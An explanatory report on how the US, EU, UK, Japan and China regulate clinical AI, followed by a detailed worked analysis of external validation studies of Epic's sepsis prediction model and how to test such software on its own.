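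None of this is likely to become a rule soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. It authorized the first change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly gave it the power to do so. Its decisions on the first generative AI devices may set the standard in the same way.

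### Master files for the underlying model

Many developers build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. Hall Render notes that this model may influence which questions the product refuses and how it formats its answers. The device developer often does not know how the model works, and the model's supplier may update it without warning.

The FDA proposes that suppliers could voluntarily give it a confidential master file on the model. Device developers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in a MedTech Dive interview to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company that uses it. A file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data,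 its known failures in healthcare, and a commitment to give notice of updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device developer would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

The proposal's weakness is that it is voluntary. A supplier that earns little from medical devices has little reason to prepare a file, and the FDA asks in the paper what would make one useful. The commitment on updates is probably the most valuable part. A developer can test a product thoroughly without knowing the model's architecture, but those tests lose their value if the model then changes. Innolitics advises developers to negotiate contracts that guarantee a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, which they can do without waiting for the FDA. If a supplier refuses, rerunning a standard set of test cases every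 night would at least reveal large changes in behavior.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

Another proposal in the paper would let the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale if the developer promised stronger monitoring afterwards. The developer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics considers this the paper's most important idea, arguing that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of people and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything.

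How well the exchange works depends on how much the monitoring can detect. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and 1 in 5,000 leads to an injury, which makes ten injuries a month. If clinicians review 500 random conversations each month, they have about a 10% chance per month of seeing a harmful one. They would typically take seven months to find the first, by which time about 70 people would have been injured. A premarket study of 500 conversations would have had the same 10% chance of finding the problem, so Innolitics is right that small studies miss rare harms. But clinicians who review only a small sample after release will often miss them too, and patients will be injured in the meantime. Developers would need a much larger sample, or a way to pick out the riskiest conversations, as well as reports from patients and hospitals.

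Premarket testing is better at catching common failures. If a chatbot mishandles one emergency in 20, testers will find out within a few hundred cases, and there is no good reason to let the public discover it. The FDA could reasonably accept uncertainty about rare harms while requiring firm evidence about frequent ones. Owens told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be, which is a reason to strengthen them before relying on them more.

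Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange readily. Its guidance on benefits and risks already allows data gathered after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence for De Novo and premarket approval decisions, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. The quality rules for device makers also have a gap. They require new verification when a company changes its design, but an AI product's performance can drift even when the company changes nothing.

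### Doubts about legal authority

The FDA says the discussion paper does not address whether its ideas fall within the agency's existing powers. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals appear to fit within existing processes but the monitoring proposals may need new authority. The FDA can make further studies a condition of premarket approval, but it has narrower power to demand them for products cleared through 510(k), the route nearly all AI devices take.

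Another doubt is whether the FDA or the states should regulate software that does a doctor's work. The FDA regulates products, while states license the people who practice medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and warn of confusion between regulators. If software examines a patient's history, makes a diagnosis and writes a prescription, a state medical board could treat it as an unlicensed practitioner even though the FDA treats it as a device. Assessing the software for "competency", as a licensing board would assess a doctor, makes the overlap more obvious. The Chamber has a related legal concern. It says the two-axis risk grid should guide how much evidence a developer gathers but should not become a new device classification, because existing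 law already determines a device's class and regulatory route.

### TEMPO and the first generative devices

The FDA is already testing a version of this exchange in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Companies in the pilot can offer digital health devices to patients and collect real-world data without the premarket authorization they would normally need. The pilot runs alongside ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays providers for results in treating chronic conditions.

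One participant is Limbic, the AI therapy company. A product exempt from review can still have evidence behind it. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes Limbic's public evidence as including prospective clinical testing and plans for monitoring and for changes to the foundation model. The value of the pilot will depend on whether the companies can compare their patients with similar people who did not use the product. Many people with depression improve without treatment, so improvement among users alone would not show that a therapy agent works.

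Neither a place in TEMPO nor a breakthrough device designation is FDA authorization. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority review. In late November 2026 the FDA gave it to software that drafts radiology reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Similar tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners already had the designation. The government said in September that there were no authorized generative AI devices, and no authorization appears to have been announced between then and early December.

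The count of generative AI devices depends on the definition. UpDoc describes its app as the first FDA-cleared software with a patient-facing large language model. In an earlier background paper, the FDA defined a generative AI device as one in which generative methods are "integral". UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose, which may explain why the agency does not count the app, although patients would probably regard the conversation as integral.

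Some products built on foundation models are not generative. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth software that uses such a model to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A developer can test how accurately the software finds and locates abnormalities in the ordinary way, by comparing its output with known answers.

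### Transparency rules for health-record software

Hospitals also get AI tools through their electronic health records, often ones that the FDA does not review. A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers some of these tools. The health department's technology office finalized it in December 2023, and the rule's decision-support requirements took effect at the start of 2025. They apply to companies that seek federal certification for their health-record software, as most large vendors do.

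When such a vendor supplies a predictive tool with its software, the hospital must be able to see 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include its intended use, uses the developer warns against, its training data, the results of external validation, and how often the developer updates the model. The vendor must also assess and manage the tool's risks. HTI-1 sets no minimum accuracy, and on some points a vendor can comply by stating that it has no information. Such a statement is still useful, because a buyer would want to know that nobody has tested a sepsis score outside the hospital that built it.

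In December 2025 the same office proposed a successor, HTI-5, which would remove these model-card requirements as part of a broad cut in certification rules. Vendors' duties won't change unless the office issues a final rule. Hospitals can protect themselves either way by requiring the same disclosures in their purchase contracts. A large hospital system could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and would lose more if the federal requirement disappeared.

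### State laws on clinical AI

States have moved faster than the federal government on chatbots and on how clinicians use AI. Their laws differ in what they restrict:

- Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025, though therapists there may still use AI for administrative work. Steptoe reports that Rhode Island followed in June 2026.
- California has required clinics and hospitals since January 2025 to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI wrote, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Since January 2026 it has also barred AI products from implying that they are licensed health professionals.
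- Texas has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis and to review the records it creates.

Utah has gone in the opposite direction and approved pilots in which AI handles some prescriptions.

California's exemption for reviewed messages relies on professionals to catch errors, but it does not require anyone to measure how often they do. A doctor who approves 80 drafted messages in an evening may miss a wrong dose and still satisfy the law.

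State officials can also use older laws. Steptoe describes a lawsuit that Pennsylvania filed in May 2026 against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. The state accuses it of practicing medicine without a license, alleging that its bots posed as psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid license number. In San Francisco, a court has combined a dozen product-liability cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental-health harms. Such lawsuits can address products that the FDA has never reviewed, but only after someone has allegedly been hurt.

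A product cleared by the FDA can still violate other laws, and the law firm McGuireWoods lists restrictions on the practice of medicine among the issues that organizations using clinical AI must address. A therapy agent could be exempt from premarket review under TEMPO and still be illegal to offer in Illinois. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Unless a court or Congress overrides these laws, a company with patients in several states has to check the rules in each one and may have to switch off some features for patients in certain states.

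## Finding out what the law requires in the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere

FDA clearance does not allow a company to sell a medical product in Europe. Two European Union (EU) laws cover most clinical AI. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, applies to software with a medical purpose whether or not it uses AI. The AI Act of 2024 covers many industries and adds duties for high-risk systems, but most of those duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Great Britain still regulates devices under rules from 2002 and plans to change them.

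### Device classes in the EU

As in the United States, a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends it for. Software is a device if it is intended to diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease, but not if it only stores or transmits records. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support whose reasoning a doctor can review, so a program that checks a prescription against guidelines could be exempt from FDA review but still need a certificate in Europe.

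Rule 11 of the regulation classifies most clinical AI by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause.

| What the decision could cause | Class | Outside review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III | Yes |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Lesser harm, for other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Not applicable, because the software informs no such decision and monitors no bodily process | I | Usually no |

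Read literally, the rule would put the sepsis alert in class III, because a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed can die. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the output influences care, much as in the IMDRF scheme, so an alarm that drives care in a critical condition is in the lower class IIb. The guidance is not binding, so a developer should agree on the class early with the organization that will review the product.

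That organization is a notified body, an independent and usually private company that a national authority has approved to assess devices. It audits the developer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, complaints and corrections. It also examines the technical file, which covers the product's design, risk analysis, software tests and clinical evidence. It examines the file of every class III device, but may examine only a sample of the company's class IIa and IIb devices. It audits the developer again at least once a year. A notified body mostly reviews evidence that the developer has produced, so a weak study design can go uncorrected unless a reviewer objects to it.

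### What a clinical evaluation contains

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, whatever its class. The developer writes a plan that states the intended purpose, the target patients, the expected benefit and the outcomes that would demonstrate that benefit. The developer then appraises the scientific literature, all available clinical studies of the device, and the alternatives that patients already have. After the device goes on sale, the developer must keep collecting clinical data and update the evaluation.

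EU guidance divides the evidence for software into three parts. For the sepsis alert, the developer would show that the signs it uses are associated with sepsis, that the software processes them correctly, and that its output is clinically useful in the intended patients. A developer can often support the third part with stored records, but these don't show how nurses respond to the alarms.

The rules are stricter if the developer runs a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people. "A sufficient number of intended users" must take part, in a setting that represents normal use. The regulation normally requires a clinical investigation for class III devices, with exceptions, but a developer of a class IIb alert may be able to avoid one by justifying other evidence.

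The regulation also requires developers to "reduce as far as possible" the risk of use errors that arise from a product's design and surroundings, and to consider users' training and experience. Most developers meet these requirements by following an international usability standard that includes tests with users. Like the FDA's human factors tests, these tests usually check whether people can operate the product safely, not whether they rely on it too much.

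### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act treats a medical AI product as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Class IIa, IIb and III software is therefore high-risk, while most class I software is not. A developer that wrongly classifies its product as class I avoids both the outside review and the high-risk duties.

| Duty | Article | What it would mean for the sepsis alert |
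|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test against thresholds set in advance |
| Data quality | 10 | Use records that represent the intended patients, and look for bias |
| Documentation and logs | 11 and 12 | Keep a technical file, and record events automatically so that someone can trace a failure |
| Instructions | 13 | Tell the hospital how accurate the alert is, where it fails and how staff should oversee it |
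| Human oversight | 14 | Let staff understand, ignore, override and stop the alert |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Declare accuracy figures, and show that the software copes with errors and faulty inputs |

Much of this resembles good practice under device law. Article 14 goes further by requiring developers to design systems that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which is known as automation bias and which few laws mention so directly.

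Knowing about a bias does not prevent it, though, and a developer could try to meet Article 14 with a warning on the screen, a training slide and an off switch. But Article 9 requires testing to ensure that a system meets all the high-risk requirements, including those in Article 14. If oversight has to be effective and testing has to show compliance, the developer arguably needs to test whether real users notice wrong outputs. A company could reply that it only has to check that the controls work and the instructions are clear, and the act does not settle the point.

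In practice, technical standards may settle what the law requires, because a developer that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply. These standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites this as one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". They must also make sure any input data they control suits the system's intended purpose, keep logs for at least six months, monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the developer if they think it presents a risk. Device law gives hospitals far fewer duties. Still, a hospital could appoint a well-trained senior nurse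 as overseer and never measure how many of the system's false alarms or missed cases the nurse catches.

The 2026 amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

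### The dates that now apply

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the first deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

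| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI literacy duty began, in its original form |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the act began to apply, including the duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Developers of content generators sold before August 2026 had to start marking their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify where device law or other product law makes an AI Act duty unnecessary |
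| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed sensitive uses, which include emergency patient triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies for devices must have applied for approval under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices that need a notified body |

A triage tool can be both a medical device and one of the listed sensitive uses. Its developer follows the device procedure for the assessment, but would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

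A further concession lets a developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. (The 2024 act made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which had until August 2030.) A company could sell an alert to private hospitals in July 2028 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years. The company would also have a reason to put off a major improvement, because a significant change would subject the product to the full requirements.

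### Whether to remove the overlap

Developers complain that the two laws make them do the same work twice. Both require risk management, a quality system, technical documents and monitoring after sale. A company with ten employees might spend months on a second set of documents without making patients any safer, and a shortage of qualified reviewers could delay useful products.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, would simplify the medical device rules and change how the AI Act applies to devices. It would move devices from Section A of the act's list of product laws to Section B, where the act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. Lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into the product law instead. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national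 governments, must both agree to the proposal, and they appear to be still considering it. The July 2026 amendments left medical devices in Section A, so both the device rules and the AI Act still cover them.

The amendments moved machinery to Section B and ordered the Commission to put equivalent AI safety requirements into machinery law by August 2028. This shows that lawmakers can simplify the law without dropping safety requirements. Supporters of a similar move for medical devices can also argue that notified bodies already understand clinical evidence, and that one law is easier to enforce than two.

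The argument for keeping both laws is that they address different risks. In the 2026 law, the European Union lists bias, unpredictable behavior, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI. The act lets a developer keep one risk management system and one quality system for both laws, so developers can already avoid some of the duplication.

Moving devices to Section B could also remove the hospital's duties. Lawmakers are meant to copy the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into Section B product laws. Those requirements would include designing devices for human oversight, but not the Article 26 duties on hospitals to assign competent overseers and monitor the system.

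The 2026 amendments offer a narrower solution. The Commission can limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law protects people equally well, but it cannot use this power to reduce a hospital's duties under Article 26. This approach is better for clinical AI because it removes duplicate paperwork and keeps the hospital duties that device law lacks. The Commission could still do harm if it treated device law's rule on use errors as equivalent to Article 14, since neither that rule nor the usual tests deal with overreliance.

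### The United Kingdom's present rules

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to AI with a medical purpose, as the regulator, the MHRA, explains in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device law. The British rules derive from older EU directives and often put software in a lower class than the EU's Rule 11 would. The same software for calculating a risk score could therefore need assessment by a notified body in Ireland but only registration in Great Britain, where developers of class I devices declare for themselves that their products comply. NHS organizations and their suppliers must also meet clinical safety standards for health software.

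The 2002 regulations require developers to reduce the risk of use error "as far as possible", in nearly the same words as EU law, but they contain no special requirement for human oversight of AI. Some products fall outside the regulations. According to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, published by the British health technology news site HTN, the MHRA has confirmed that some ambient scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Nobody has to measure how carefully the clinician reviews the output. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, has begun to examine the use of such tools in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026).

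### What the AI Airlock has found

The MHRA runs a test program called the AI Airlock, in which developers, regulators and health services work through the regulatory problems that AI products raise. Taking part does not authorize a product for sale, so the program mainly produces findings about the rules and testing methods.

The MHRA supports the use of predetermined change control plans, which the FDA already accepts, but acknowledges in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* that the 2002 regulations don't formally provide for them. A developer that wants to retrain a model every few months therefore has no settled way to get the changes approved in advance.

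The MHRA's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report* describes another workshop, on AI in tests on samples such as blood. In the report, the MHRA describes performance evaluation as showing that a product is accurate, reliable and clinically relevant. That description does not mention joint performance.

The third phase of the Airlock opened for applications in October 2026 and will test ways to monitor products after hospitals start using them.

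### What the National Commission recommended

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Over a year it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN reports that 73% of respondents in its research disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People who choose to respond may be more worried than average, but the results are consistent with the gaps in the 2002 rules.

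The Commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. The best known is a staged authorization, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and strict limits, and would earn fuller authorization by performing safely in real use. The Commission also wants:

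- continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working life
- a public, searchable source of safety information, including adverse incidents
- a new classification system that deals with self-declared class I products
- contracts that state which risks the developer controls and which the hospital controls
- fines for developers that break the law
- MHRA guidance on human factors in the design and testing of AI devices.

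The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October. Acceptance has not changed the law. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the government has committed to "exploring" staged authorization, and that the MHRA promised draft guidance on product changes by December 2026 and will consult on classification in 2027.

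Staged authorization could produce good evidence about how well staff and the product perform together, because real staff would use it under observation from the start. But the Commission expects the first sites to be hospitals that can show they are ready for AI. If doctors there caught 80% of a product's errors and doctors elsewhere caught 40%, three times as many errors would get through at the other hospitals, and the first stage would not reveal the difference. The regulator could require at least one ordinary hospital to take part before granting full authorization. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a research charity that worked with the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

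### Japan's guide and China's rules on online care

Japan regulates diagnostic and treatment software under its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act. In April 2026 the government-backed Japan AI Safety Institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector*, which covers many of the products that this law leaves out. The guide applies to text-based products built on large language models, such as health chatbots, medication reminders and tools that help doctors write records.

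The guide is not a law, but its scope is useful. Under the guide, developers should evaluate "the complete product", including the interface, databases, output controls and disclaimers as well as the model. They should consider ten topics, including misinformation, fairness, privacy, robustness and unintended use, from the first design to daily operation. The institute warns that a product sold for general use may in effect become a medical device if people use it as one. General-purpose chatbots raise the same problem in the United States.

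The guide has sections on four kinds of checks just before release: numerical tests, attempts to provoke failures, expert review and outside evaluation. It has no separate section on trials with intended users. The institute acknowledges that healthcare's criteria for how much safety is enough are not yet well developed.

In 2022, China's health authorities issued trial rules for online consultations that forbid AI software to replace the doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. The rules are clearer than a general duty of oversight, and they would rule out pilots like Utah's. But like California's exemption for reviewed messages, they do not specify how carefully the doctor must check the software's output.

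### Duties to test with users

| Source | Operative words | Does it require measurement of users? |
|---|---|---|
| EU device law, design | "reduce as far as possible" | Not expressly, though developers usually run usability tests |
| EU device law, clinical investigations | "a sufficient number of intended users" | Users must take part, but many products can avoid such a study |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | Arguably, if read together with the testing duty in Article 9 |
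| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "the necessary competence, training and authority" | No, the hospital assigns an overseer and monitors the system |
| Great Britain, 2002 regulations | "as far as possible" | Not expressly, and guidance on human factors for AI is planned |
| Japan, 2026 guide | "the complete product" | No binding duty |
| China, 2022 online care rules | AI may not replace the doctor | No, the rule reserves the decision for a doctor |

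None of these documents expressly requires a developer to compare people's decisions with and without the AI, or to count how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

Two hospitals could each appoint trained overseers with the authority to reject an output, and their compliance files could look identical even if staff at one caught 90% of the wrong outputs and staff at the other caught 20%.

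There are reasonable objections to a universal legal duty. A study with enough users is expensive, its results may not transfer to another hospital, and a low-risk tool may not justify the cost. Regulators could limit the duty to products that rely on human review as a safety control. If a developer's risk analysis assumes that nurses will catch most errors, the developer should have to show that they do. The EU could put this requirement in the standard for Article 14 without amending the AI Act, and the MHRA could put it in its planned human factors guidance. Hospitals can already ask developers, before signing a contract, what share of errors reviewers catch.

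## Testing the software on its own

A computer can run software through thousands of stored cases in an afternoon, so a bad product should fail here, before it reaches staff or patients. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the version, including the threshold and any local tuning.
2. Write down the pass mark before seeing any results.
3. Choose cases that played no part in building the model.
4. Repeat the test at more than one site.
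5. Report results for each important group of patients.
6. Try damaged, unusual and out-of-scope inputs.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example because independent researchers have tested it often. Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022, but many hospitals kept the old one. A manager who hears that "the Epic model" has an AUROC of 0.9 therefore needs to ask which version was tested, what threshold was used, and whether the hospital had retrained the model on its own records.

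### The first version at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction software on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (about 7%), and the AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the software flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%.

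Most of the alarms were false, even though the specificity was about 83%. Of every 1,000 patients, 70 develop sepsis, and the alarm sounds for 33% of them, or 23. It also sounds for 17% of the other 930, or 158. So 23 of 181 alarms are correct, or about 13%. The unrounded counts, 843 of 6,971, give the reported 12%.

Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically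 meaningful.

Timing matters because a doctor's suspicion shows up in the patient's record. In a later Michigan study, the first version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The figure fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Since 53% is close to random, the software added almost nothing when a warning would have been most useful.

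In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's reply to the 2021 study. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients clinicians might otherwise have missed.

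Epic was right that a hospital should choose the threshold to fit the user. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than 67% of the cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but the model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each one.

### The second version at other hospitals

For the second version, Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company also let hospitals retrain the model on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each site, they found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity.

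| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four sites, and its results were in line with or above Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 at three of them. But testing at a single site would have been misleading, because Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

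The table also shows why a buyer has to set the pass mark before seeing the results. Suppose a buyer had required a sensitivity of at least 60% and a positive predictive value of at least 20%, which means no more than four false alarms for each correct one. Three sites would have passed and Michigan would have failed. A buyer who saw Michigan's results first could easily have set the minimum positive predictive value at 10% instead.

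The last column also affects the sensitivity figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The software caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

The definition of sepsis still makes a large difference to measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They trained it on records from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from 2024. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

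Measured performance also depends on whether scores are evaluated per hospitalization or per hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of the sepsis model without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. With one score per hospitalization, as in most studies, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When each hour's score was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true one rose to 24.

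The drop in AUROC may be larger than a hospital with a retrained model would see. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with the same eight-hour window. But the finding of many false alerts is well supported. At the four health systems in the table, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, however, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that early false alarms suppressed later correct ones, so a hospital that plans to silence alerts should test the software with silencing switched on.

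Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic's most recent reply, reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, was that most of those studies covered first-generation models and that the 2026 study of four health systems independently validated the current one. That is a fair answer for hospitals that have upgraded, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version, compared with 95 on the second.

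### Results by patient group

An average can hide a group for whom the software works badly. Tuttle and colleagues reported results by age at a threshold of 25.

| Age | Sepsis cases | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

The software's AUROC is highest for the youngest patients, but at the threshold in use it missed about two-thirds of their sepsis cases, because young people rarely score as high as 25. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the hospitalizations but about 60% of the false alarms. A developer who reported only AUROC by group would miss both problems.

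Grouping patients by how they arrive is just as informative. At Mass General Brigham, about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and few of them had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants to use the alert on its wards should look at the lower figure.

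Wong, Currey and colleagues found no large differences by sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. But some groups in these studies contain only a few dozen sepsis cases, so a serious difference could easily go unnoticed. The developer should publish the number of cases beside each result, and collect more cases where a group is too small to judge.

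### Damaged, unusual and out-of-scope inputs

Stored records contain data problems only as often as they occurred in practice, so a stress test adds more on purpose. For a sepsis score, a tester could delete the blood count, delay it by two hours, swap the units of a temperature reading or attach one patient's results to another's record. The developer should decide beforehand how the software should respond to each change. Usually it should show "no score available", because a nurse could take a low score as reassurance.

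The software at Mass General Brigham assumed that patients with no oxygen entry were breathing ordinary air. That is a sensible guess for most people, but if a patient is on high-flow oxygen and the field is blank, the score may come out too low. A tester can check for this by blanking the field in the records of very sick patients and seeing how far their scores fall.

COVID-19 exposed hospital software across the country to unusual inputs. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in Epic sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had canceled elective surgery. Developers could not have tested for COVID-19 in 2018, but they could have tested the software on a ward full of patients with severe influenza and counted the alarms nurses would get.

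Out-of-scope inputs are cases that the intended-use statement excludes, such as children or pregnant patients for the hypothetical alert described earlier. To pass, the software must withhold a score for these cases, even if the score would have been accurate.

### How many cases are enough

The earlier example of prescription renewals used the rule of thumb that if n cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 5%, for a 95% upper limit, and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

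One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases. Fixing the fault creates a new version of the software, which needs to be tested on new cases. The 299 cases that the old version passed don't count toward the new version's test.

Testers must count in n only the cases in which that failure could occur. Software can miss sepsis only in a patient who has it. To include 300 such patients, a tester needs about 4,300 patients where 7% develop sepsis, or about 13,600 where 2.2% do.

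The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that they resemble the cases the software will meet in use. Cases in medical data are often not independent. The typical patient in the 2026 Michigan data had 93 scores, so 300 clean scores might come from three or four people. The same problem arises when a tester writes 30 scenarios for a chatbot and rewords each one ten times. If the chatbot handles all ten wordings alike, the tester has only 30 independent cases, and the upper limit is 10%.

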